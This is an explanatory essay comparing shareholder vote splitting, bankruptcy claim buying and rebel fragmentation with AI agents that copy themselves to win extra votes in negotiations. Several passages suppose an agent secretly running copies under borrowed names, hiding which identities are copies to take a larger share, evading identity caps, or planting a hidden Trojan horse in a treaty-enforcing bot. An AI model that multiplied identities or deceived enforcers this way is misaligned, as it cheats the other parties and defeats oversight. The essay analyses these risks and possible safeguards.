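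Under English law, a scheme of arrangement needs the agreement of a majority in number of those voting, and that majority must hold 75% by value of the shares voted. Simmons & Simmons' *An attempt to defeat a scheme of arrangement by splitting shares fails* (2017) quotes this test from section 899(1) of the Companies Act 2006. The court cannot approve a scheme that fails either part of the test, but it can refuse one that passes both.

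The headcount began as a rule for creditors of insolvent companies, presumably to stop a few large creditors from deciding the vote. Lawmakers left it unchanged when they extended schemes to shareholders of solvent companies in 1900, according to the Companies Registry's 2009 consultation paper, *"Headcount" Test for Approving a Scheme of Compromise or Arrangement*. White & Case's *The Flawed Headcount Requirement on Schemes of Arrangement* (2014) illustrates the balance with 51 members who own one share each and 49 who own ten each. Either group can block a scheme, so neither can impose one on the other.

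Copies add heads but no value, so they help an agent with only one part of the test. Suppose B and C own 90% of the data by value and A owns 10%. With one identity each, B and C can pass a division without A. If A registers one copy, it has two of the four heads, and B and C no longer have a majority. If A instead owned 80% of the data, it would already meet the value test, and two copies would let it pass any division alone. Shareholders have split shares to try to block a vote at the Welsh company Dee Valley and to try to pass one at the Hong Kong company PCCW.

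### PCCW: hundreds of new shareholders

In late 2008, two shareholders who together owned 47.72% of PCCW, Hong Kong's leading telecommunications company, offered to buy out everyone else. They first offered HK$4.20 a share and later HK$4.50. Many small holders thought this too little. They also objected that PCCW would then pay the bidders and their associates a special dividend of at least HK$18.1 billion, while the buyout would cost only about HK$15.9 billion, as the law lecturer Lam recounts in *Whither Headcount Test in Scheme Privatisations of Hong Kong-listed Companies?*

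The company adjourned the first shareholder meeting on 30 December and held a second on 4 February 2009. The bidders could not vote. Of those who did, 1,404 holders with 82.83% of the voted shares supported the scheme and 859 opposed it, so it passed both tests. The court's figures, reproduced in Webb-site.com's *PCCW – Grounds of Appeal* (2009), show when these voters had joined the register:

| Joined the register | For | Against |
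|---|---|---|
| Before the bid | 116 | 829 |
| After the bid | 1,288 | 30 |

Of the 1,288 new supporters, 940 joined after the first meeting. Webb-site.com, which had passed an anonymous tip to the regulator, looked up 18 earlier Hong Kong privatisations and found that an average of only 57 holders had voted in each.

The largest batch of new holders came from an insurance company. One of its regional directors bought 500,000 shares on 5 January, took them out of the electronic clearing system as 500 lots of 1,000, and passed them through five team heads to insurance agents. Holders of 494 of these lots voted for the scheme. The director said the shares were a bonus for subordinates. But the director's secretary had obtained 500 to 600 proxy forms from the secretary of a senior executive at one of the bidders. Phone records also showed five calls between the director and the executive on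 the day of the purchase.

Without those 494 votes, the scheme would still have won by 910 to 859. The judge at first instance found that two stockbrokers had also organised votes. One had arranged for 150 people to hold single lots and had apparently paid for most of those lots. The other had 175 clients whose shares came with an offer to buy them back. If all of these people voted for the scheme, the three groups supplied 819 votes, and without them the scheme would have lost by 585 to 859.

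The regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), seized the voting records at the meeting. Over the next six weeks it interviewed 91 witnesses and analysed more than 6,000 voting records and about 2,000 other documents, according to the SFC's *Court of Appeal publishes ruling in PCCW case* (2009). The SFC told the court that splitting and other artificial arrangements had produced over 800 of the 1,404 votes in favour.

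The first judge approved the scheme anyway. She thought the bonus explanation was as likely as a plan to influence the vote, and no Hong Kong rule prohibited what the brokers had done. Since a court could not discard votes cast against a scheme, she also thought it unfair to discard votes cast for one. Webb-site.com replied that a rigged approval forces people to sell their shares at a price they refused, whereas after a rigged rejection they keep their shares and the bidder can still make an ordinary offer.

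The Court of Appeal stopped the scheme the day before it would have taken effect, and in April 2009 unanimously rejected it. The judges held that the manipulation was so extensive that they could not be sure the vote was fair. They called it a form of dishonesty that frustrated the purpose of the law, and said a court could object to it without a specific ban. In Lam's summary, they also held that courts should disregard the extra votes because the people who cast them had purposes the other shareholders did not share. Otherwise anyone who wanted a particular result could make the vote meaningless by registering shares in the names of willing helpers.

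Splitting was also cheap. Each lot cost about HK$3,500, but its owner would get HK$4,500 back if the scheme went through. According to the Companies Registry, taking one lot out of the clearing system and registering it in a new name usually costs HK$6 in fees, less than one US dollar. For someone who kept the benefit of the shares, these fees were most of the cost of adding a person to the headcount, though they also had to find that person.

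### Dee Valley: real people with one share each

In November 2016, the English water company Severn Trent offered £84 million for Dee Valley, one of two Welsh water companies. Employees feared for their jobs, and customers feared their service would suffer. In December, one employee spent £8,420 on shares and offered a single share to anyone who "wanted their say". On 3 January 2017, the employee submitted forms transferring one share to each of 443 people. Within two days the company had registered them all, adding them to the 830 shareholders who had previously been entitled to vote. Another employee then lodged proxy forms for most of the new shareholders, all against the takeover.

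At the meeting on 12 January, 363 members with 87% of the voted shares supported the scheme and 32 opposed it. Counting the newcomers would have raised the opposition to 466, although they held only about 0.03% of the voted shares. Just 331 of them could have blocked the takeover, at a cost of roughly £6,000.

The PCCW court could withhold its approval, but in Dee Valley a failed headcount would have left the court with nothing to approve. Two days before the meeting, the company therefore obtained an order allowing the chairman to reject votes from the gifted shares, provided the chairman reported both results. The chairman rejected 434 votes. In February the High Court upheld the rejection and approved the takeover.

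*Dee Valley Group plc*, an account by Erskine Chambers, whose barristers represented both sides, explains the judge's reasoning. The opponents relied on the principle that shareholders may vote as they like, and on an 1877 case in which vote splitting had succeeded at an ordinary company meeting. The judge answered that at a court-ordered meeting, members must vote in the interests of their class of shareholders as a whole, and the court may protect the meeting from manipulation that would defeat its purpose. Because the newcomers had accepted a free share after the company called the meeting and all voted the same way, the judge inferred that they had joined only to defeat the scheme and could not have considered the interests of the class.

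Nobody doubted that the new shareholders were real people. More than 300 of them told the company that they wanted to save their own or a relative's job, or were worried about customers, suppliers or the local community. The employee said there was no agreement about how they would vote. The judge accepted that splitting was objectionable even if the new shareholders were sincere.

The ruling is hard to reconcile with the judge's view that the interests of a class are complex and not purely financial. Erskine Chambers asks why a long-standing small shareholder may consider jobs when someone who joined last week may not. Tsagas, in *Use and Abuse of Power in Changes of Corporate Control*, criticises the judge for not discussing this timing. Tsagas also objects that the court decided whether the scheme had passed the vote by using its power to judge fairness, which it has only after a scheme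 passes. The opponents had permission to appeal but dropped the case, which would have cost them about £80,000. *Corporate share splitting the grand scheme of things* (2017), in the magazine IFLR, describes the facts as very unusual and the wider implications as far from clear.

The newcomers were more like recruited allies than copies, so a forum that gave each verified principal one vote would have counted all of them. The court rejected their votes because of how, when and why they had joined.

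### A veto without any splitting

In June 2014, a Hong Kong developer tried to buy out the small shareholders of its subsidiary New World China Land. Holders of 99.84% of the voted shares agreed, but the scheme lapsed because 494 of the 749 shareholders counted had voted against it, New World China Land announced. The objectors owned about 6,500 shares each on average, and together they held 0.037% of all the company's shares. Nobody suggested that the objectors had split their holdings. The share price fell 16.93% after the vote, according to the South China Morning Post's *New World China Land share fall after shareholders scuttle buyout proposal*.

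The fall suggests that the offer was well above what the market thought the shares were worth without it, so the veto was costly for everyone except the objectors. The objectors' defence is that a scheme would have forced them to sell. The SFC wanted Hong Kong to keep the headcount even after PCCW, and supporters of the headcount argue that without it a few holders with most of the capital could push through a proposal that most shareholders oppose. The SFC also said it had intervened over share splitting only twice in 20 years. Lam replies that that count may miss splitting by opponents, because a scheme that fails the headcount never reaches a court.

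The headcount is also a poor count of people. A fund manager may invest for thousands of clients and still count as one head. In 2009, a single nominee company held about 72% of the shares issued by companies listed in Hong Kong, for investors whose own names were not on the registers. For the New World China Land vote, a court ordered that each broker, bank or investor who had instructed the nominee directly be counted as a head, but this added only 68 heads.

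Herbert Smith Freehills, which acted for Severn Trent, warned that if the Dee Valley votes had counted, holders of tiny stakes could have threatened to block takeovers unless the bidder paid them off. The outsider who registers for a seat and sells its consent is in much the same position, except that a shareholder must first buy a share.

### How lawmakers changed the test

About 197 of the 241 responses to Hong Kong's consultation supported abolishing the headcount. The government at first planned to keep it and let courts waive it. But for takeovers and share buy-backs, the law that took effect in March 2014 replaced the headcount with a rule that a scheme fails if the votes against it exceed 10% of all votes attached to *disinterested shares*, meaning those that the bidder and its associates do not hold. The Companies Registry's *Arrangements, Amalgamation, and Compulsory Share Acquisition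 in Takeover and Share Buy-Back* describes this as a balance between protecting minorities and the principle of one share, one vote.

Splitting shares among more holders doesn't change the percentage of shares on each side, so the new rule in the 2014 law removes the incentive to do it. But the rule protects small holders only when they own enough shares between them, however many of them object. The 859 opponents of the PCCW buyout held only about 8% of the shares that the bidders wanted to buy, so the scheme would have passed under the 2014 law without any splitting.

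New World China Land's vote took place three months after the reform, but the company was incorporated in the Cayman Islands, where the headcount test still applied. The Cayman Islands abolished the test for shareholder schemes in 2022.

In Britain, an official review had recommended abolishing the headcount test before the 2006 Act. The government refused, and Lord Goldsmith, then Attorney General, told the House of Lords that share splitting was only a "theoretical possibility". Schemes still need a majority of heads. Since 2020, companies in financial difficulty have also had the option of a *restructuring plan*, which needs 75% by value in each class but no majority in number. Restructuring GlobalView's *Revised Practice Statement for Schemes of Arrangement and Restructuring Plans* (2025) describes new court guidance that supplements the legislation on both procedures and applies to cases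 begun from January 2026.

Australia has let its courts waive a failed headcount since December 2007 because opponents might split their shares. No Australian court had used the power by 2017, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Court stops share splitting from de-railing a scheme of arrangement*.

| Procedure | Support needed by value | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| English scheme | 75% | More than half |
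| English restructuring plan | 75% | None |
| Hong Kong takeover or buy-back scheme | 75%, and objections of no more than 10% of disinterested votes | None |
| Other Hong Kong shareholder schemes | 75% | More than half, unless the court waives it |
| Hong Kong creditors' scheme | 75% | More than half |
| Australian shareholder scheme | 75% | More than half, unless the court waives it |
| American bankruptcy plan | Two thirds | More than half, counting claims |

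### Buying claims in American bankruptcies

Hong Kong kept the headcount for creditors because the government thought small creditors were unlikely to manipulate a vote by assigning parts of their debts to other people. American cases show that a large creditor may instead buy up small creditors' claims.

A class of creditors accepts a bankrupt American company's plan if the claims voted in favour make up at least two thirds of all claims voted by amount and more than half by number. *Numerosity Unwound* (2022) notes that every court to address the point has counted claims instead of creditors, as the statute's wording requires. In the 1997 case *Figter*, a creditor bought 21 of the 34 claims in a class, and the appeals court let it cast all 21 votes against the plan, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler (2015).

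In a later case, a lender whose loan was secured on the debtor's property bought only small claims in another class, which gave it more than half of that class's votes at low cost, according to Chapman and Cutler. The bankruptcy court threw out those votes as cast in bad faith. The appeals court held in its 2018 opinion, published by FindLaw, that buying selected claims to block a plan is not bad faith in itself, even if it hurts the other creditors. A finding of bad faith requires some evidence of an ulterior motive beyond the lender's "enlightened self interest" in protecting its loan.

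The American courts are thus much more tolerant than the English judge, who expected shareholders to consider the interests of their class. One possible justification is that buying claims does not create new votes. The class in *Figter* had 34 votes before and after the purchases, and each seller chose to give one up. A can get B's vote this way only if B agrees to sell, but A can copy its own agent without anyone's consent. A creditor could still multiply its votes if each of its contracts with the same debtor counted as a separate claim. *Numerosity Unwound* examines whether they do, a question similar to whether to count agents or their principals.

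### What changes when the heads are agents

Dee Valley shows a weakness in Bennett and colleagues' proposal to count token votes twice, once by tokens and once by their square roots. An attacker could still block a measure cheaply by splitting tokens across accounts to win the square-root count, so a group that would be badly hurt by deadlock should be wary of this remedy.

Company registers made the splitting easy to see because they recorded who had acquired shares and when. British companies can also legally demand to know who has an interest in their shares. A forum could keep similar records of who registered each agent and who pays for it. But if A runs copies on its own machines under borrowed names, only A may have the records that connect them. The SFC could seize documents and interview witnesses, but an ordinary online forum does not have those powers.

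Splitting shares also took time. In Hong Kong, taking shares out of the clearing system took a few days, and registering them in a new name normally took another ten. Dee Valley's newcomers joined more than a week before the meeting, which gave the company time to go to court. Agents, by contrast, could register seconds before a vote closes. Webb-site.com suggested banning withdrawals from the clearing system between the announcement of a bid and the vote. A forum could likewise close its register when someone makes a proposal. Lam warns that shareholders might respond by splitting their holdings before any bid. Agents could do this more easily, because A could keep a thousand unused identities in every forum where it might later need extra votes.

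Finally, both cases depended on a judge who could examine the vote before the settlement took effect. If software pays out as soon as the votes are in, manipulation may be discovered too late, so the waiting period that protects against stolen votes would be useful here too. Lam notes that those who manipulate a scheme vote may lose only the deal, so without a penalty A would have little reason not to try.

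A judge might find A's copies easier to assess than the new shareholders in Dee Valley, because A's written instructions could show exactly why it made the copies. It would be harder to assess 443 people who each sent their own agent to oppose a sale. A court could ask when they joined, who paid and what they stood to lose. A forum that counts verified principals would have to count all 443 unless it had someone to weigh those answers.

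## Does copying make a settlement harder to reach?

The employees who split Dee Valley's shares wanted to stop a deal. Copying could also prevent deals that every party would like to make. Copying doesn't change what the three firms can earn together or what each could earn alone, so if an agreement was worth making before A copied its agent, there is still an agreement worth making afterwards. But the firms may use up the gains competing over how to divide them, or walk away because they expect someone to copy an agent later.

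### The copying race

Most of the examples so far let only A copy. If the firms divide the money per head and all of them can register more identities, they are in a *Tullock contest*, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. In the simplest version, each contestant's expected share of a prize equals its share of the total effort.

Let *n* parties divide a sum *S*, and let each identity cost *c*. A party with *x* identities, facing *y* that belong to others, keeps

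*Sx*/(*x* + *y*) − *cx*

One more identity brings in about *Sy*/(*x* + *y*)², and the party keeps buying until that amount falls to *c*. If all the parties do the same, *y* = (*n* − 1)*x*, so each buys

*x* = *S*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*c*)

Together the parties spend *ncx* = *S*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which doesn't depend on the price. Each party ends up with *S*/*n*². Identities come in whole numbers, and Mazorra Roig and Della Penna proved that there is an equilibrium in which the number each party buys is one of the two whole numbers nearest to *x*, chosen at random if necessary.

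Suppose a buyer offers three firms $90,000 for their data, an identity costs $1,000, and each firm could sell its own part of the data elsewhere for $15,000. Each firm buys 20 identities, receives $30,000 and keeps $10,000. A firm that foresees this will stay out of the negotiation and take the $15,000. Without copying, the firms would agree whenever the sale brought more than *n* × $15,000, or $45,000, ignoring the price of each firm's first identity. When they race to buy identities, the sale must bring more than *n*² × $15,000, or $135,000.

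By the time a firm decides whether to sign, it can't recover what it paid for its identities, so it compares $30,000 with $15,000 and signs. The race to buy identities is therefore more likely to keep firms away from the talks than to make them reject an agreement at the end.

If only one firm copies itself, it has a reason to stop early. If A holds four identities and the others hold one each, B and C get $15,000 apiece, which is what they could get elsewhere. With a fifth identity, A would push them below that and lose the sale. But A can stop in time only if it knows what the others could get elsewhere.

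The firms can save the deal by first paying each firm $15,000 and dividing only the $45,000 surplus per head. Each then buys ten identities and ends up with $20,000. In this model, such a rule always leaves each party with its disagreement payoff plus 1/*n*² of the surplus. But buying identities still wastes $30,000, and each firm has a reason to exaggerate what it could get elsewhere.

A cap on identities saves more. If each firm may register at most five, all of them do so and their shares stay equal.

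| Arrangement | Identities per firm | Each firm spends | Each firm ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra copies | 1 | $1,000 | $29,000 |
| Cap of five identities | 5 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Only the surplus divided per head | 10 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Everything divided per head | 20 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| No sale | 0 | $0 | $15,000 |

The cap works best when identities are cheap. At one cent each, a cap of five would cut each firm's spending from $20,000 to five cents. A cap of 1,000 would still cut it to $10, so the cap doesn't have to be low if every firm keeps to it.

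A cap on identities has to bind everyone. If A evades it and registers 50 identities while B and C stop at five, B and C's shares are only $7,500 each, and they leave the negotiation. Enforcing the cap requires knowing which identities share a principal. Reid and colleagues distinguish "federated" systems, where several organisations put their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, from open systems with no central authority. A cap is realistic in a federated system because the members can write it into the rules.

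A firm with cheap computing power might prefer the race. If A pays $500 per identity while B and C pay $1,000, A ends up with 60% of the identities and keeps $32,400, more than the $30,000 or so it would keep under a cap if identities were nearly free. But B and C would keep only $3,600 each, so they would refuse to take part. That would leave A with $15,000, so A should accept the cap too.

### Promises that copying could undo

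War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be a division that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why they may fight anyway if one side expects to grow stronger. That side can later demand more, and nobody can hold it to a promise not to. Its opponent may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different explanations of war.

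The weakening side fights if it expects more from fighting now than from the best settlement it can rely on. That settlement is everything the other side can hand over today, plus whatever the weakening side can still insist on once it has weakened.

The three firms face this problem if they can reopen their agreement after A multiplies. Suppose the buyer will pay $20,000 now and $100,000 in a year, and the firms will divide the second payment per head when it arrives. Each firm could instead sell its part to someone else for $25,000, but only today. An equal split of both payments would give each firm $40,000.

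Let *F* be the first payment, *L* the later one, *d* what a firm could get elsewhere and *a* the share of *L* that A will be able to take. Even if A gives up its whole share of the first payment, B and C together can count on only *F* + (1 − *a*)*L*. They refuse if

2*d* > *F* + (1 − *a*)*L*, that is, if *a* > (*F* + *L* − 2*d*)/*L*

Here the limit is 70%. If B and C expect A to have four identities next year, they can still count on about $26,700 each, and a deal is possible. If they expect five, A would take 71% of the second payment, and B and C could count on only about $24,300 each. They would sell elsewhere, and A would get $25,000 instead of $40,000, even if it had never intended to copy its agent.

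Letting B and C copy too doesn't help either. All three would then expect a race over the second payment, which would leave each with about $11,100 from that payment and $17,800 in total.

But if A has savings, it can pay B and C to sign. It would need less than $1,500 to make up for five identities and about $13,300 for ten. The firms could also fix the shares in the first contract and keep it in force until everyone agrees to change it. A could then already veto any change, so its copies would add nothing. The problem arises only when the parties leave the shares to a later vote or count.

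Copying fits Powell's argument unusually well because it can shift power quickly. An army usually takes months or years to grow, so the two sides can adjust their terms along the way. Qiu's *Rebel Strategies and the Prospects for Peace* models rebels who switch from guerrilla to conventional fighting once they are stronger, and who delay the switch while they expect to grow. A can multiply its agents within minutes of the vote that matters, which leaves no time to adjust the terms.

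### How many parties are there?

The parties can also fail to agree because they don't know how many of them there are. Suppose a buyer offers $120,000 for the data, and each real owner could sell its part elsewhere for $15,000. A fourth identity, D, claims to own some of the data, but B and C can't tell whether D is a real firm or A's copy. If D is real, an equal split of the surplus gives each of the four $30,000. If D is a copy, there are only three owners, and the same rule gives each $40,000.

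B and C can make one final offer. If they treat D as real, everyone accepts and they get $30,000 each. If they offer D nothing, the result depends on who D is. A copy will give in, because A still gets $40,000 instead of $15,000. A real firm will refuse, and the sale will fail. If *p* is the probability that D is real, B and C each expect

$40,000 × (1 − *p*) + $15,000 × *p*

from offering D nothing. That is more than $30,000 whenever *p* is below 40%. At 30%, they expect $32,500 each from taking the risk, so they take it and lose the sale three times in ten. No one has to copy anything for this to happen. D may be an honest owner whom the others don't believe.

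Letting B and C make a second offer might not help. A's copy would then have a reason to refuse the first offer in order to look like a real owner, so B and C would learn little from a refusal.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that when every participant knows the number of parties, some sharing rules can resist false identities and still distribute nearly the whole sum, unlike the rule described earlier, which pays out less as more identities register.

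Divided political movements seem to cause similar trouble. In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013), Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham used annual data on the internal structure of self-determination movements and found that more divided movements were much more likely to end up in civil war. Cunningham attributes this to worse problems of both commitment and information, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty. Factions also often have real differences, unlike copies of A's agent.

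### More identities without more interests

In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, David Cunningham (2006) gives several reasons why wars last longer when more parties must approve a settlement. Fewer agreements satisfy everyone, the parties know less about each other, and they have more opportunities to change allies or hold out for better terms. These reasons apply much better to real parties than to copies.

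If the three firms could each get $15,000 elsewhere, a sale for $120,000 leaves a surplus of $75,000. A real fourth owner with the same outside offer would reduce it to $60,000, because that owner would also need at least $15,000 to agree. A's copy leaves the surplus at $75,000, because it accepts whatever A accepts and so doesn't rule out any agreement.

The copies don't all need to join the talks either. If ten of twelve identities belong to A, one of them can speak for the rest. This cuts the number of delegates from twelve to three, and the number of pairs that might want to talk privately from 66 to three.

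Copies can also make A easier to predict. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a population of identically motivated agents provides large datasets for predicting its members' behavior. If B has seen a thousand of A's agents haggle over small contracts, it should have a good idea of when the next one will give in.

These advantages depend on A admitting which agents are copies, and A often has a reason not to. If B and C believe a copy is a separate owner, A might collect $60,000 instead of $40,000.

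### Treaty bots

A could try to prove that it won't copy its agent by letting another agent police it. Bostrom and Shulman use the term *treaty bot* for an AI system that enforces an agreement. They think treaty bots could make deals possible when the terms call for judgement, which ordinary contracts handle badly. The three firms could build one to hold the buyer's money, watch how many agents each firm uses, and withhold payment from any firm that exceeded the cap.

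The firms would first have to trust the bot. They could build it together so that all of them understood how it worked, but this fails if A can hide a "Trojan horse" in it, a weakness or secret function that B and C can't detect. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less expert party could design the bot and the more expert one inspect it. But if B and C know little about AI, they may be unable to design a good enough one. Bostrom and Shulman expect that many treaty bots would need to be at least as intelligent as humans in general.

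The bot would also have to find A's copies. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that would have full access to a private computer, report any violation and then discard its memories of everything else. This would protect A's secrets, but the inspector could examine only the computers it knew about, and A could run copies on rented machines under someone else's name.

A much simpler program could avoid this problem by holding the money and paying each firm a third of every instalment. B and C would then no longer care how many agents A had, and the program wouldn't need to count anyone or judge anything. Fixing the shares in this way is far easier than proving that nobody has made copies.

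The firms would still have to agree on the shares. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them, although it could correct some errors of reasoning that prevent agreement. They hope that credible commitments could discourage "hardball" tactics, but the same technology could support those tactics. If each of the three firms built an agent irrevocably committed to rejecting any share below $60,000, they would demand a total of $180,000 and the $120,000 sale would fail.

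Irrevocable commitments can even make copies useful where they otherwise wouldn't be. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show this for several games, including Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms in a standard version of this game earn $16,000 each. If one irrevocably splits into two units that compete with each other, all three sellers earn $9,000, so the firm that split gets $18,000 in total. If its two units could still coordinate, they would do best to produce as one firm, and the firm would gain nothing by splitting. A tool for binding agents therefore helps the parties reach a settlement only if they agree on what the agents must do.

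### Do armed groups split to gain seats?

Peace talks offer some evidence on what happens when a new party can claim a seat. *The hidden costs of power-sharing* (Mehler and Tull, 2005) argues that mediators in Africa encouraged rebellion by giving armed groups a share of government in return for peace. Its main example is the RCD, a Rwandan-backed movement that began a rebellion in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1998. The Lusaka agreement of 1999 promised national talks in which every participant would have equal status. As soon as the agreement set those terms, RCD leaders began to break away and form their own groups, including RCD-National and RCD-ML, which then split again.

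According to Mehler and Tull, the leaders created these groups because they expected mediators to admit them to the talks. The mediators then discussed at length whether and how to do so. The original RCD eventually received one of the country's four vice-presidencies.

The breakaway leaders wanted offices for themselves, so they are more like copies that want their own money than like A's loyal copies. A closer parallel comes from the same country in the early 1990s, when it was called Zaire and President Mobutu created dozens of parties to weaken an already divided opposition.

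The incentive to split was widespread. Of the 19 peace accords that Mehler and Tull count in Africa between 1999 and 2008 in *The Local Arena of Power Sharing*, 18 promised rebels some form of power-sharing. But a few cases don't establish how often groups split to gain seats.

*Fueling Factionalism?* (Duursma and Fliervoet, 2020) tested whether peace talks are linked to splits in rebel groups, using data on wars from 1975 to 2011. Each of its 1,818 observations covers one government and one rebel group in one year of active fighting. Other things being equal, a rebel group had a 0.5% chance of splitting in a given year without a peace process and a 3.3% chance with one.

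They also compared stages of the process with years in which there was none:

| Stage of the peace process | Chance of a split that year |
|---|---|
| No peace process | 0.7% |
| Talks continuing without an agreement | 11.6% |
| Agreement signed | 2.9% |

The baseline differs slightly from 0.5% because this comparison uses a separate statistical model. Duursma and Fliervoet found no significant increase while the parties were carrying out an agreement.

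These effects are large, but they are based on about 29 splits. Governments may also be more likely to negotiate in wars where the rebels are already close to splitting. When Duursma and Fliervoet compared only observations that were similar in other respects, the odds of a split were about 3.3 times as high with a peace process as without one, down from 6.4 times. The result was still statistically significant, but this matching could not remove all the differences between the two sets of wars.

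The data also don't show why the groups split. Some rebels leave because they reject any compromise. In the Philippines, for example, a faction left its rebel group in 2011 because the group's leaders were negotiating for autonomy instead of independence. Others leave because they distrust the person who represents them, or because a pause in the fighting makes a new group less likely to be attacked.

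Duursma and Fliervoet describe one motive that closely matches copying. They quote the political scientist Nicholai Lidow, who wrote that more factions "could provide more seats at the bargaining table and a better total payout". A leader could therefore split a group on purpose while secretly keeping control of every part. The study doesn't estimate how often this happens, and a successful deception would appear in its data as an ordinary split.

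Worldwide data from 1975 to 2013 support the broader finding. In *The rise of rebel contenders*, Fjelde and Nilsson (2018) found that negotiations and democratic concessions both raised the risk that new rebel groups would appear. The risk was lower when existing groups had strong ethnic networks or a leftist ideology. But Duursma and Fliervoet report that only 59 of the 149 new groups Fjelde and Nilsson identified during ongoing wars came from splits. The other 90 had no known ties to existing groups, so they were more like outsiders who register for a seat.

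Talks can also bring groups together. In a review for mediators, Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham (2016) lists coalescing as one effect of peace processes, along with intentional and unintentional fragmentation. Similarly, B and C may appoint a joint negotiator once they see A adding identities.

Giving rebels government posts doesn't always encourage further violence, either. In *Peace for our time?*, Ottmann (2020) examined the first five years after 65 settlements in Africa and Asia, counting deaths in fighting between signatories and armed groups that had not signed. Each additional ministry held by former rebels was associated with about 15% fewer of these deaths. Ottmann's explanation is that ministers can use state resources to reward their supporters and suppress challengers.

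By contrast, each additional arrangement of a more diffuse kind, such as regional autonomy or guaranteed seats in parliament, was associated with more than twice as many deaths. Ottmann argues that these arrangements give the signatories less control over resources and leave more room for excluded leaders to organise.

This only partly answers Mehler and Tull. They worry that a deal in one country will inspire rebels in another, but Ottmann measures violence in the country that made the deal. A fall in deaths after the signing also doesn't show that no group split to get into the talks. Together, the studies give good reason to expect more splits during negotiations, but much weaker evidence that groups split mainly to get more seats.

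Mehler and Tull want mediators to make seats harder to get by excluding groups that prey on civilians and favouring those that provide some order or security. The comparable rule for the three firms would require each party to bring its own data, which another copy of A's agent wouldn't have.

### Do more veto players prolong civil wars?

David Cunningham, in *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, examined more than 200 civil wars since the Second World War. Wars with more parties able to block a settlement ("veto players") lasted longer, killed more people and led to shorter periods of peace. Cunningham (2011), in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity*, reports that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last 13 years as a war with two.

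Cunningham compares two neighbouring countries, Rwanda and Burundi. Rwanda had two combatants, who began talks early, learned from the fighting what each could realistically demand, and signed an agreement that could have ended the war. In Burundi, talks began only after years of war, and it took another decade for all the significant rebel groups to stop fighting. Rwanda's agreement did not secure peace, however, and a genocide followed in 1994.

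The number of parties may not fully explain why some wars last so long. New groups have more time to form in a long war, so length can cause fragmentation as well as result from it. In *It Takes Two*, Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009) examined each pairing of a government and a rebel group. They argue that strong rebels bring short wars and concessions, while weak rebels can prolong a war if they operate in remote areas where the government can't defeat them. Their data supported many of these predictions. A war with several weak groups in remote areas might therefore last a long time for reasons other than the number of vetoes.

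Governments also don't always need everyone's consent at once. Olson Lounsbery (2023) notes that they may settle with one faction at a time, then negotiate with the rest or concentrate their forces against them. The three firms can't do this if the buyer wants all the data, but a group working on a shared project might be able to start without one of its members.

Cunningham's estimate is a poor guide to what A's copies would do. The rebel groups that prolong wars have their own fighters and aims, and can keep fighting after the others stop. Nine more identities would give A no new demands and no more power to carry on alone. Experiments with AI agents that fix the number of parties, as Ali did in the three-party games with GPT-4.1, don't measure the effect of copying either.

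The estimate is more relevant if cheap agents let more real parties take part. The 10,000 patients whose records are in the firms' data could never all have attended the negotiation in person, but each could send an agent. If every agent had a veto, the patients' different views about privacy and payment could make agreement very difficult, even with perfect identity checks and no copies.
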